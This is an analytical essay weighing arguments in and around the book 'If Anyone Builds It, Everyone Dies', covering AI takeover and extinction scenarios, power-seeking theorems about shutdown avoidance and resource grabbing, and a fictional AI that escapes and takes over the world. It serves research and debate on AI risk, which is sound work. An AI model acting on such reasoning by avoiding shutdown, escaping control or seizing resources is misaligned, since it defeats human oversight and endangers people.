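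*If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (The Argument, 2025) says the book assumes, mostly without argument, that nobody will soon be able to build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals beyond that. The reviewer thinks most of the intelligent disagreement with the book is about this assumption, because people who aren't worried tend to imagine a much better ChatGPT. But the reviewer also says that companies are trying to build AI employees that act independently, and that even answering a question can require an AI to plan and carry out research. A safe question-answerer would therefore help only if companies were willing not to build more independent AI.

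In 2023, MIRI's Rob Bensinger made a version of the argument that applies convergence to plans, so it doesn't require a machine to want anything. He considered all the plans anyone could write down that would succeed at something extremely ambitious, such as inventing a way to run a fast simulation of a whole human brain. If one of these plans were chosen at random, weighted by length, Bensinger thinks that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. His reasons are that a plan that powerful would involve many dangerous abilities, and that plans are more likely to succeed if they also gather resources and eliminate threats.

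The share of successful plans that are dangerous depends on how common dangerous plans were to begin with. If half of all plans involve seizing control, and those plans succeed ten times as often as the rest, they make up about 91 percent of the successful plans. If only 1 percent of plans involve seizing control, they make up about 9 percent. Bensinger gives a reason to expect the share to be higher among successful plans, but we would also need to know the starting share. A hunter-gatherer might have guessed, wrongly, that building anything as complicated as an airliner would require enslaving everybody, though the people who built airliners depended on others in ways that a superintelligence might not.

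Bensinger's version needs a stronger premise about training. He has to claim that present methods are producing systems whose plans are more like random successful plans than like those of a civilization of brilliant humans, though he concedes that neither is a particularly good approximation. Yudkowsky and Soares can allow a trained system's plans to be far from random, as long as the system is indifferent to people and has an open-ended goal. In “The Problem”, which falls between the two, MIRI argues from goal-directed systems but also says that most possible goals would be very bad for us and compares good outcomes to winning lottery tickets. That comparison is fair only if training gives developers little more control over the goal than a ticket buyer has over the draw.

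### From takeover to extinction

A machine could take permanent control and leave people alive, so premise 7 needs its own defense. Soares gives one in *But why would the AI kill us?*, starting with the energy in living things. He recalls that burning a square meter of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight from the same area, but warns that he hadn't checked the figure for years. Extra energy early on could speed up the machine's space probes, letting it reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise put out of range.

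Soares argues that the machine could mine asteroids and still take Earth's resources. The biosphere is worth harvesting if it holds more energy than collecting it would take, even though there is far more energy elsewhere. If the machine surrounds the sun to capture its light, the Earth will freeze even if the machine has no use for our bodies. People who have just built one superintelligence might also build another, and Soares thinks it would be easier for the machine to take us apart than to monitor us well enough to prevent that.

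For a machine that is completely indifferent to people, these reasons are enough. Any gain from killing us, however small, makes killing us the better plan, and a machine that expands as fast as it can would kill us without planning to. Ryan Greenblatt agrees in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that if AIs had effectively all power, and neither cared about people nor had any outside incentive to spare them, everyone would die, probably as a byproduct of industrial growth. But he puts the chance of extinction after a takeover by misaligned AIs at only about 25 percent, because he doubts that they would be completely indifferent.

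#### Slight kindness

Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The delay would reduce the resources it could eventually reach by well under a billionth. A commenter on Soares's post guesses that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion.

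Suppose a superintelligence gives human survival one millionth of the weight it gives to having all the resources it can reach, and sparing us would use a billionth of those resources. Then it values our survival a thousand times as much as the resources it would give up. It could be ruthless about everything else and still keep us alive. It might boil the oceans and put us in a shelter, which Greenblatt says would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth.

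MIRI's *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* is the supplement's reply to this hope. MIRI doubts that an AI would pick up a little concern for everything it reads about. People do seem to work that way. For example, the book compares human values to a prime number of stones, and MIRI expects at least one reader to carry forty-one stones into a house to prove a point. But MIRI suspects that this is a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure and our tribal past. Even if an AI had such a concern, MIRI mostly wouldn't expect it to survive once the AI started reflecting on and changing itself.

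MIRI also argues that having partly human values differs from giving fully human values a low weight. An AI's other preferences would distort its concern for us, much as people who want to conserve nature might still get rid of parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might want to edit them first. If it spent a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want", it might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might also count all living things as people, nearly equally, and build a paradise for nematodes because they are the most numerous animals.

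These examples are a good argument against expecting a wonderful future, but a less convincing one for extinction, because people living forever under the values of the 2020s are still alive. Many more kinds of concern for people would keep them alive than would let them flourish. MIRI presents the examples as illustrations, not predictions, and would regard a future in which humanity keeps a billionth of the universe as a tragedy, but the book's title is about everyone dying. Greenblatt's 25 percent estimate already counts people as dead if an AI drastically changes them against their will, so he didn't get a low number by ignoring that possibility.

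Greenblatt puts the chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive at perhaps 85 percent. Soares would say that Greenblatt is too optimistic about giving an AI even a little concern for people. In his view, making an AI care slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. One of Greenblatt's readers uses this to challenge the 85 percent estimate. The reader argues that an AI with real concern for people probably wouldn't have taken over, so the cases in which AI does take over are mostly cases in which developers failed badly at giving it that concern. The reader can't put the chance of even slight care above 10 to 15 percent.

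That selection effect is real, but its strength depends on whether slight kindness is as hard to achieve as full alignment, and it might be easier. A commenter on another Soares post, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, summarizes Yudkowsky as believing that human kindness depended on a long series of accidents. By the commenter's rough figures, aliens might then have a 5 percent chance of being nice and AI systems almost none. The commenter replies that the accidents are a reason not to generalize from humans, but that near-zero odds also require assuming that kindness is very strange for a mind to have. Nobody in this exchange has evidence about superintelligences that could settle the question, which is a problem for anyone whose argument requires the chance of lethal indifference to be above 95 percent.

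#### Trade

MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 5*, the supplement's index page, gives two central answers to hopes that a superintelligence will benefit us. The first is that AI is unlikely to care about us even slightly. The second, which responds to people who expect the AI to trade with us, is that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

The hope comes from the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which implies that even someone who is better than you at everything can gain by trading with you. MIRI replies that the law fails when one side gains more by overpowering the other. Yudkowsky made the same point about a paperclip maker. MIRI's example is horses, which people stopped "trading" with when cars came along. People turned the surplus horses into glue.

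Transformer's *Book Review* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't compellingly explain why humans keep monkeys around when eliminating them might serve our aims better. Soares answers a similar point, that there are still plenty of horses, by saying that some people like them. That is a reasonable explanation for monkeys too, but it concedes that a minority's affection can keep a useless species alive, which raises the question of slight kindness again.

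Greenblatt suggests a different kind of trade, in which even an indifferent AI might keep us alive if someone else offered it something in return. It might one day meet aliens who care about us, or it might make a deal with distant beings it can never contact, with each side acting on its prediction of what the other would do. Greenblatt thinks even a small fraction of powerful beings might be able to offer enough. His skeptical reader objects that the aliens would have to be sad about our absence in particular, in a way that a trillion happy beings somewhere else couldn't make up for. These possibilities are very hard to estimate, and they matter to a 95 percent conclusion mainly because it leaves so little room for that kind of uncertainty.

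#### Goals that don't call for expansion

An AI might also not want to grow quickly. It could dislike change, or a modest amount of resources could satisfy its preferences. Premise 2 rules this out for the machine in the book, but some real systems might not fit the premise. Greenblatt thinks such preferences would help only a little. If several AIs shared power and one wanted to expand, it would do so unless the others agreed to stop it or fought it. Even unambitious AIs might kill people as a side effect.

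An AI that cared mostly about the near future might be less willing to spare us if doing so meant a month's delay. But it would also have less reason to take over, since much of what it wanted would have lost its value by the time it won, and Greenblatt thinks it would be more willing to accept a deal from humans.

#### What this does to the probability

Industrial growth accounts for 15 percentage points of Greenblatt's 25 percent chance of extinction. He adds about 4 points for AIs that actively want to kill people, or do something to them that amounts to killing them. The rest comes from the takeover itself, since killing large numbers of people might help an AI win or keep power. He expects about half of all living people to die after a takeover, or roughly four billion. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, so the exact figures should be given little weight.

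They still show how much premise 7 matters. If takeover is 95 percent likely and extinction is 25 percent likely after a takeover, the chance that everyone dies is about 24 percent. If takeover is 98 percent likely, extinction has to follow it about 97 percent of the time for the chance that everyone dies to reach 95 percent. The commenter on Soares's post thought billions of deaths were "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" after a takeover, and billions of deaths could still fall short of extinction. Someone can therefore accept every premise up to the takeover and still reject the book's conclusion, although permanent loss of control with half the population dead would also be a catastrophe.

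### Which premises the reviewers dispute

*IABIED Book Review* accepts that a misaligned superintelligence would cause extinction and doubts that high-quality counterarguments exist. Greenblatt's notes are at least a serious attempt at one. But the review is right that sophisticated critics mostly dispute premise 1, which is about what training produces.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that such a central claim needs much more support, such as real examples of this kind of misalignment. *IABIED Book Review* gives one, which it says the book seems to leave out. In 2022, researchers trained an AI on a game called CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin to random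 places, the AI still ran to the end of the level and rarely got the coin.

This is the same kind of failure as the AI that collected keys and ignored the chests. It doesn't show that the wrong goal will be alien, since "go to the end of the level" is an ordinary mistake, and more varied training levels might have distinguished the two goals. Soares argued on the podcast Clearer Thinking that such mistakes wouldn't stay ordinary, because slight deviations in a small, dumb AI can become very large once it is smarter. The book's main evidence for this is the analogy with human evolution. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, replies that no engineer was overseeing evolution, ready to pause it, test the results and make changes. He also thinks near-future AI might be capable enough to contribute useful ideas about alignment while remaining safe enough to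 work with.

Collier makes two further criticisms of premise 1. The first is that today's most advanced systems learn from human writing, and their bad behavior has had understandable causes. For example, chatbots flatter their users because flattery keeps people coming back. The second is that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would design an AI's mind by hand, yet the book treats the fact that developers grow AIs instead of designing them as evidence that AIs will have strange values. This isn't a problem for premises 3 and 4, which aren't supposed to depend on how developers build an AI. It is more damaging to premise 1, because if Yudkowsky would expect alien values from either method, little of his confidence can come from the fact that developers grow AIs.

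Collier also complains that the book barely mentions fast takeoff, a sudden jump from AI less capable than humans to AI far more capable, and doesn't defend it. She thinks the book's argument needs it, because gradual progress would give people more than one chance to learn how to control these systems. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on it. Kraus similarly doubts that there is a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first AI strong enough to be fatal. As Christiano argued in response to the 2022 list, developers could have only one try at the first system able to win and still learn from the ones before it. The more gradual the progress, the more those earlier systems would resemble the first dangerous one, and the harder it would be to justify near-certainty that developers will fail.

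The reviewers disagree most openly about premise 6. In three chapters of the book, a fictional AI named Sable steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. Kraus points out that this requires a lot of neglect by the people in the story. Sable's developers do no real safety testing, and intelligence agencies that detect its cyberattacks blame human hackers. Better security and cheap AI monitors might have stopped it. The reviewer for The Argument thinks this is the strongest part of the authors' case, and compares people facing a superintelligence to five-year-olds who plan to trap their parents and eat ice cream. Parents can nearly always see through the plan, because the children don't know what would give it away. Even if somebody gave the children a good plan, they wouldn't carry it out reliably. Kraus's precautions seem more likely to work against an AI somewhat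 smarter than people than against the superintelligence in the book's title.

Some defenders of the book argue for a much lower probability of ruin than Yudkowsky and Soares do. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers a critical review by the philosopher Will MacAskill. In the discussion of that reply, MacAskill responded to the argument that a race to superintelligence carries at least a 10 percent chance of ruin because it's hard to be more than 90 percent confident that everything will go right. He said that a 10 percent chance was neither what Yudkowsky and Soares argue for nor what he was arguing against. Doubting the optimists is enough to support a 10 percent risk, which could justify drastic precautions, but getting to 95 percent takes positive evidence that training will produce the indifferent machine described in the supplement and that such a machine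 would leave nobody alive.

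## Checking the takeover step against the power-seeking theorems

The takeover step needs the best-plan claim, and Arbital offers only intuition about how many goals that claim holds for. Several researchers, including Soares, have tried to replace the intuition with proofs about idealized agents. How much the proofs help depends mostly on how the researchers counted goals and described the agent's environment.

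### How Turner and colleagues define power

The best-known theorems are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The paper models the world as a finite set of states. At each step the agent chooses an action, which moves it to another state or leaves it where it is, and it receives the reward for the state it ends up in. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 10. A policy is optimal if no other policy collects more discounted reward on average, and the paper uses optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents.

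Power, in this model, is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward an optimal agent collects starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which Turner and colleagues subtract because the agent is already in s and its choices can't change that reward. The fraction in front converts the remainder into an average reward per step. The formula averages over many possible reward functions, each representing a different goal.

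Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 0.5, the average of a single draw. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there gets the higher of two draws, which averages 2/3. With n such states to choose from, its power is n/(n + 1). The first few states therefore add a lot of power, and the hundredth adds almost none.

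This notion of power is broader than power over other people, and it depends on which reward functions go into the average. If we were certain that an agent got reward only for being shut down, the shutdown state would give it the most power possible.

The main result is about permutations, which are the different ways of assigning the same set of rewards to the states. Suppose going left leads to one permanent state and going right leads to a choice of two. Whenever the left-hand state has the highest reward, we can swap its reward with that of a state on the right, and then going right is best. Each reward assignment that favors the left therefore has a partner that favors the right. The general theorem is that if the options down one path include a relabeled copy of the options down another, the first path is optimal for most permutations of any reward function. "Most" here means only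 that at least as many permutations favor the first path as favor the second.

### One shutdown state and nine others

Suppose an agent can end up permanently in any of ten states. One is shutdown, and in the other nine it is still running. The agent cares only about its average reward over an endless future, so the rewards it collects before reaching its final state don't matter. The rewards for the ten states are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, one for each state.

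There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to assign these rewards. Shutdown gets the reward of 10 in 9! = 362,880 of them, exactly one tenth. In the other nine tenths, the best policy keeps the agent running. If there were 99 other states instead of nine, the best policy would keep the agent running in 99 percent of the assignments.

These figures are shares of reward assignments, not of trained systems. The nine-tenths figure depends only on the number of end states, so it would be correct even if developers trained a thousand systems that all gave shutdown the highest value and therefore all shut down. It would also be correct if all thousand gave shutdown the lowest value.

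To turn the share into a probability, we need an assumption about training. Suppose developers succeed in giving shutdown the highest value with probability q, and the result is effectively random if they fail. The probability that the system avoids shutdown is then 0.9 × (1 − q). If q is 50 percent, this probability is 45 percent, and adding more end states could never raise it above 50 percent. For it to reach 95 percent, q would have to be below 5 percent, however many end states there were.

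Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their count gives every permutation of a reward function equal weight, although some may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking. That worry is reasonable, but it concerns how designers choose reward functions, which the theorem doesn't model.

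The count also differs from the one in Arbital's best-plan claim, which covers goals that fit into a computer program of at most 1,000 bits. A thousand different rewards can be permuted across a thousand states in about 2^8,529 ways, but there are only about 2^1,001 strings of up to 1,000 bits, so nearly all the permutations are too complex to fit. They resemble a random lookup table more than a goal like "make paperclips". A strategy could therefore be best for most permutations without being best for most compact goals, or the other way around.

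### Where the results apply

The theorems assume that the agent always knows which state it is in and always acts optimally. The result about paths also requires that the agent can't reach the states down either path by making a different first move. So it generally doesn't cover an agent that can try one room, come back and try the other, and many real choices are reversible in this way.

The results also depend on how patient the agent is. If γ is 0, the agent cares only about the next state, so having more options afterward gives it no reason to choose a path. The shutdown result applies to agents at the other extreme, which care only about their long-run average reward. It covers where these agents end up, not which states they pass through on the way. A robot might pass through the middle of a room even though, for most reward functions, it wouldn't stay there forever. Shutdown is different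 because the agent can't leave it, so an agent that wants to end up anywhere else has to avoid it entirely.

More power isn't always better, even in this model. In one example, going north leads to a position with a choice of three end states, and going northeast leads to one with a choice of two of those three. The northern position has more power (3/4 versus 2/3), but going north is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour unless the end state with the highest reward is the one that going northeast can't reach.

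Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more generally, including for suboptimal agents. They also write that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI will seek power.

### Agents that aren't optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. It requires only that the agent's way of making decisions be retargetable, meaning that somebody can redirect it by changing its settings. The paper's simplest example comes from Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes, and death is best in two of them. In either of those two, swapping death's value with that of either fruit gives an assignment in which he stays alive.

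In general, suppose that for every setting that leads an agent to choose from a small set of outcomes, n distinct settings lead it to choose from a larger set instead. Then at least n times as many settings favor the larger set. The theorem covers many kinds of agent, including one that ignores its rewards and picks an outcome at random. That agent would keep Pac-Man alive two times out of three, without any interest in staying alive. The theorem can apply to it because the count depends on how many outcomes each choice leaves open, not on the agent's goals.

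Turner and Tadepalli speculate that the result extends to advanced systems trained with reinforcement learning. Changing the reward would presumably change the goals that a system learns, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. Most settings of the reward might then produce systems that seek power. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), makes a similar prediction "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". But a footnote in the paper with Tadepalli cites Turner's argument that capable training methods don't necessarily produce systems that optimize their training reward. Yudkowsky and Christiano agree with him, so a theorem that depends on systems doing so is a poor fit for Yudkowsky's argument.

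Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to close this gap. They consider every reward function for which a trained agent's behavior in training was optimal. In CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level, these include rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end. They assume the agent has learned one of these functions, picked at random, and put it in a new situation where it can shut down or keep going. If there are n states it could keep returning to often enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the reward functions lead it to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is again at least 90 percent.

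The result covers trained agents, but it depends heavily on two of its assumptions. The first is that the agent can't reach any state from its training once it is in the new situation. Each state has its own separate reward, so the agent learns nothing in training about states it hasn't seen. In this model, a robot that had learned to shut down on request in a thousand rooms would have learned nothing about shutting down in the next one. Real networks do generalize from one room to another, although Yudkowsky is right that they may do it badly when the change is large.

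The second assumption Krakovna and Kramar make is that an agent receives the reward for shutting down only once, whereas in the earlier theorems it keeps receiving that reward on every step after shutdown. Suppose the shutdown reward is 10 and some other state gives a reward of 1 on every step. With γ = 0.99, staying in the other state forever is worth about 100, so the agent keeps running even though the shutdown reward is ten times as large. If it received the shutdown reward on every step, it would shut down. They also assume that no state has a negative reward. If continuing to run gave a reward of −1 on every step and shutdown gave 0, shutting down would be the better choice.

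### A model of taking resources

Turner's theorems and their extensions are about keeping options open. An older model, from *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), is about resources, which brings it closer to the book's argument. The model divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent distributes its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. Actions can use up resources, produce new ones or do neither. The agent scores each region by its final state and chooses the strategy with the highest total score.

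Much of their argument is about what they call a cheap lunch, a series of actions in one region that pays back everything it uses and yields something extra. Solar panels are an example, since they eventually return more energy than it took to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems about when an agent would take one:

1. If the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there doesn't interfere with some optimal strategy elsewhere, then at least one optimal strategy takes some resource-producing action in the region.
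2. If the resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal strategy takes some resource-producing action in the region.
3. The second result still holds if the agent cares about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere is greater than the most the region's condition could matter to it.

For example, suppose the agent values the best state of our region 10 units more than the worst. If it could gain 12 by using our resources elsewhere, it is sure to take some of them. If it could gain only 8, the third theorem doesn't apply.

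Taking some resource-producing action in our region could mean only putting one solar panel on an empty roof. The stronger conclusion, that the agent strips the region bare, comes from an example called the Bit Universe. In it, each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or permanently burned out. Burning a bit gives the agent one unit of energy, which it can use to change a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, and it cares more about some regions than others. If our region has eight bits, the agent doesn't care about it, and there are at least eight 0s elsewhere, then every optimal strategy burns at least seven of our eight bits.

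Even if the agent cares about our region, it will turn nearly every bit there into a 1 or burn it. People who wanted a particular pattern of 0s and 1s would lose it either way.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out several simplifications in their model. The agent is more or less omniscient. It stands outside the world it acts on, so self-preservation doesn't fit naturally into the model. The regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, and other agents appear only as part of a region whose reactions the agent can predict.

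The second theorem is the closest of these results to the book's argument. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a machine that doesn't care about people, has a use for more resources and finds good plans, which are roughly the theorem's conditions. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that we already knew an agent indifferent to humanity wouldn't treat us well, just as he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. This is a fair comment on how much the theorem adds, but it also comes close to granting the conditional claim that the book needs. The argument then depends on whether developers would build an indifferent machine.

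Thorstad also says that designers could have the agent give the human region a large weight. But in the Bit Universe, a large weight only makes the agent value 1s in our region more, whatever the people there want. To protect us, designers would also have to get the agent to value the right things about the region. Thorstad's other suggestions include capping utility and having the agent ignore any action that people would probably judge catastrophic. These might work, and the theorems don't rule them out. Benson-Tilsen and Soares themselves recommend looking for goals that remove the incentive, or for agents that don't maximize anything.

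### Is avoiding shutdown the same as takeover?

Thorstad's 2026 paper makes three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues. He first points out that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown, while the argument for catastrophe needs the catastrophic pursuit claim. Turner and colleagues connect the two with a conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say they don't yet formally understand when, or whether, that happens. Thorstad adds that their definition of power fits any goal, so an agent that puts itself in the best position to save the whales is seeking power in their sense.

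He is right that the theorems don't prove the conjecture. The best reply is that people switch machines off, so an agent that wants to be sure of staying on has a reason to control people. But it would need a further reason to prefer controlling people to hiding, copying itself or being too useful to switch off.

We could also put takeover directly into the model. Suppose an agent can reach ten end states while people remain in control, and 100, including those ten, if it takes over. The best of the 100 will be outside the original ten for 90 percent of permutations, so takeover is part of the best plan for those permutations if it is certain to succeed and has no drawbacks. This looks like the result the takeover step needs.

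However, the share of permutations that favor takeover doesn't measure how much any of them favors it, and the gain may be very small. If the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, as before, the best of ten averages 10/11, or about 0.91, and the best of 100 averages about 0.99. If a failed attempt leads to shutdown, which is worth 0.5 on average, trying to take over raises the expected reward only if it has a better than 83 percent chance of working.

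A paperclip maker would gain far more than this, so even a risky attempt might be worthwhile. But that is because its goal is open-ended, which is the second premise of the book's argument. Counting permutations doesn't tell us how common such goals are.

### Dreamland

Thorstad's second objection is that a simple change to the environment reverses the result. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most permutations.

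In the case with ten end states, suppose we replace shutdown with 91 different ways of counting sheep, each of which the agent can continue forever. The world outside the machine is the same in both versions. But there are now 100 end states, and one of the harmless ones is best in 91 percent of permutations, whereas shutdown was best in 10 percent.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders with two bad options. If they accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, developers can remove the danger by building a Dreamland. If they say a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, they can no longer rely on counting states, which was their reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown.

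The second option is better than it looks. A machine that wants paperclips would give every state in Dreamland the same low value, because none of them contains any paperclips. We should therefore count only the differences between states that a goal is about. For goals about the outside world, the outside world probably contains more of these differences than a sealed room does. If so, a machine with most such goals would still have a reason to avoid both shutdown and Dreamland.

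But accepting this reply means abandoning the exact percentages. Nobody knows how many differences matter to a typical goal, and many states of the outside world would also count as the same to a paperclip maker. The reply also leaves out agents that have goals about their own internal states and might be happy in Dreamland. Thorstad has shown that the percentages depend on how we divide the world into states, so anyone who uses them to predict a real system's behavior has to defend that division.

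### Permuted values and a given agent

Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. He imagines an agent that values shutdown at 3 and nothing else above 2, so it shuts down. If we moved the 3 to a state in one of the rooms, the agent would go to that room. But it has no reason to care what it would do if its values were different. The same is true if it is uncertain about its rewards, since it already takes that uncertainty into account when it decides.

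The permutations must therefore be about how easily the agent could have turned out differently. On this reading, an agent that accepts shutdown is lucky, because a slightly different training run could have given it permuted values. Thorstad doubts this because he expects a superintelligence's values, like his own in the example of the old lady, to come from learning rather than luck.

The count is most defensible as a starting point for someone who knows nothing about how an agent got its values. Turner and colleagues suggest using it this way, but note that we do know something, because designers try to choose good rewards. Krakovna and Kramar's result can't justify the stronger reading, because they assume a random choice among the goals that fit the training data, and Thorstad questions whether training resembles a random choice.

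This doesn't make Thorstad's optimism about training correct. What developers reward could make shutdown less attractive than it would be under a random assignment. For example, a system rewarded for finishing tasks can't finish any while it is off. We have to look at training to find out which influence is stronger. If MIRI is right that developers have almost no control over a system's goals, near-certainty may be justified, but the theorems give no reason to believe this about developers.

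### The strongest claim each result supports

None of these results establishes the catastrophic pursuit claim for systems that people are likely to build. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) reaches a similarly limited conclusion, that the idea of power as a convergent goal contains some truth but may not help much with prediction. The table gives the strongest claim each result supports if its assumptions hold.

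| Result | Strongest claim it supports | What it counts over |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues, on keeping options open | Best-plan, for taking the path with more options | Permutations of any reward function |
| Turner and colleagues, on end states | Best-plan, for avoiding permanent shutdown | Permutations of any reward function, for agents that care only about long-run average reward |
| Turner and Tadepalli | Pursuit, for choosing from the larger set of outcomes | Permutations of a retargetable agent's settings |
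| Krakovna and Kramar | Pursuit, for avoiding shutdown in an entirely new situation | Reward functions that fit the agent's training, each equally likely |
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares, first theorem | Weaker than usefulness: taking resources does no harm to the agent's goal | Agents indifferent to a region with a suitable cheap lunch |
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares, second and third theorems | Best-plan, for taking some resources | Agents that care less about a region than its resources are worth to them elsewhere |
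| Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Bit Universe | Best-plan, for stripping a region almost bare | Agents in the example that are indifferent to the region and have enough 0s to change elsewhere |

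## Checking whether a misaligned system would choose takeover

The power-seeking theorems count how many goals favor keeping power, but mostly leave out what an agent would have to give up to get it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he might fail and he values the time it would take more than the money. Unlike Thorstad's moral reasons for not robbing a bank, these reasons would apply just as well to someone with no morals.

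A common answer is that a superintelligence could gain power with little downside. Gallow replies that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the downsides small is assuming something about the agent's desires. If an AI's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, it has no reason to develop advanced technology first, because that would delay the milk. He is right that some downsides depend on what the agent wants, but others, such as the risk of getting caught, should shrink for almost any agent as it becomes more capable.

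### Desires drawn at random

Gallow doubts that a smart machine must have desires, or that training it for a task would give it arbitrary ones. He grants both points for the sake of argument and imagines a superintelligence, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Before we learn anything about her, we expect every possible world to satisfy her equally well, and we think she is as likely to like a given world more than we expect as she is to like it less. We also can't infer from how much she likes one world how much she likes any other.

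If Sia has only two options, she is equally likely to prefer either. With more options, she is biased toward those that leave less to chance. Suppose she can choose outcome A for certain, outcome B for certain, or a coin flip between C and D. If her value for each outcome is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the coin flip is her best option 29 percent of the time, while A and B are each best about 35 percent of the time. The coin flip averages two values, so it is less likely than a single outcome to have a very high value.

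Gallow finds two other biases, toward keeping the agent's present desires and toward choices that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias toward survival, self-improvement, better technology or resources. By his definition, a bias toward an option means only that she is more likely to choose it than if she picked at random. If she has ten options and a 12 percent chance of choosing one of them, she is biased toward that option but will probably choose another.

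An option that leaves an agent more choices later can also be more likely to kill it. Suppose Sia can stop now or play a round of Russian roulette, and she faces the same decision after each round she survives, up to a total of ten rounds. She has eleven plans, from stopping immediately to playing all ten rounds, and ten of them begin with pulling the trigger. If she were equally likely to commit to any of the eleven, she would have a 91 percent chance of playing at least one round.

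The biases could also conflict when she considers a takeover. There may be many plans that begin with gaining power, which makes it more likely that one of them is best. But a plan to overthrow humanity leaves a lot to chance because it depends on how people react. A world without people might also contain fewer choices, since other agents keep giving us new decisions to make. Gallow doesn't know which bias would be stronger in real decisions.

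His critics raise two good objections. First, they argue that we should ask about Sia's first steps instead of her complete plans. If 99 of 100 lottery tickets are red, any two tickets are equally likely to win, but the winning ticket is probably red. Similarly, Sia might be equally likely to prefer either of two particular plans even if nearly all her best plans began with improving her technology. Second, they argue that real desires aren't independent across worlds. An agent that loves a world with a billion paperclips will presumably also like one with a billion and one. For such an agent, more control can keep bringing large gains.

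Aaron Kingsley Clark's argument in *The Veto Variable* (2026) doesn't rely on random desires or on how common different goals are. If an agent has a fixed goal that takes time to achieve, and people might stop it before it finishes, then reducing the chance that they intervene helps with that goal, other things being equal. But Clark concedes to Gallow that if we know only the direction of an effect and not its size, we can identify an incentive but can't predict what the agent will do. The agent might remove the people, obey them, influence them or make itself indispensable to them, depending on the drawbacks of each option.

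### When power is nearly absolute

Tarsney also uses random goals, but he starts by defining power. An agent's plan affects how probable each possible final outcome is, and the agent has more power in one position than in another if its plans can produce a wider range of these probabilities. If the stronger position offers everything the weaker one does and more, an agent that maximizes expected utility is more likely than not to choose it. If the range is wider in every direction, as it might be with more money or energy, the agent is practically certain to choose the stronger position. Survival usually gives an agent more power in at least the first sense, since a living agent could always do nothing and get the same result as a dead one.

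Most real choices fit neither case, because they make some outcomes possible and rule others out. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and reliably predict which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can give any one of them a 25 percent chance, leaving the other nine with about 8 percent each.

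To predict which position an agent will choose, we have to know something about its goal. An agent that is happy with anything except one disaster should choose the first position, where it can avoid the disaster for certain, over the second, where it has only a 92 percent chance of avoiding it. An agent that wants one particular outcome should choose the second position, because its chance of getting that outcome is 25 percent there and 11 percent in the first.

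Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception because no option is better for an agent, whatever outcome it wants. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney thinks most maximizers would be tempted by it unless they expected to do very well without it or had to give up a lot to get it. He expects instrumental convergence to be much less useful for predicting how AI systems would behave in a world with many powerful agents, where none could hope for total control and seeking it would be risky.

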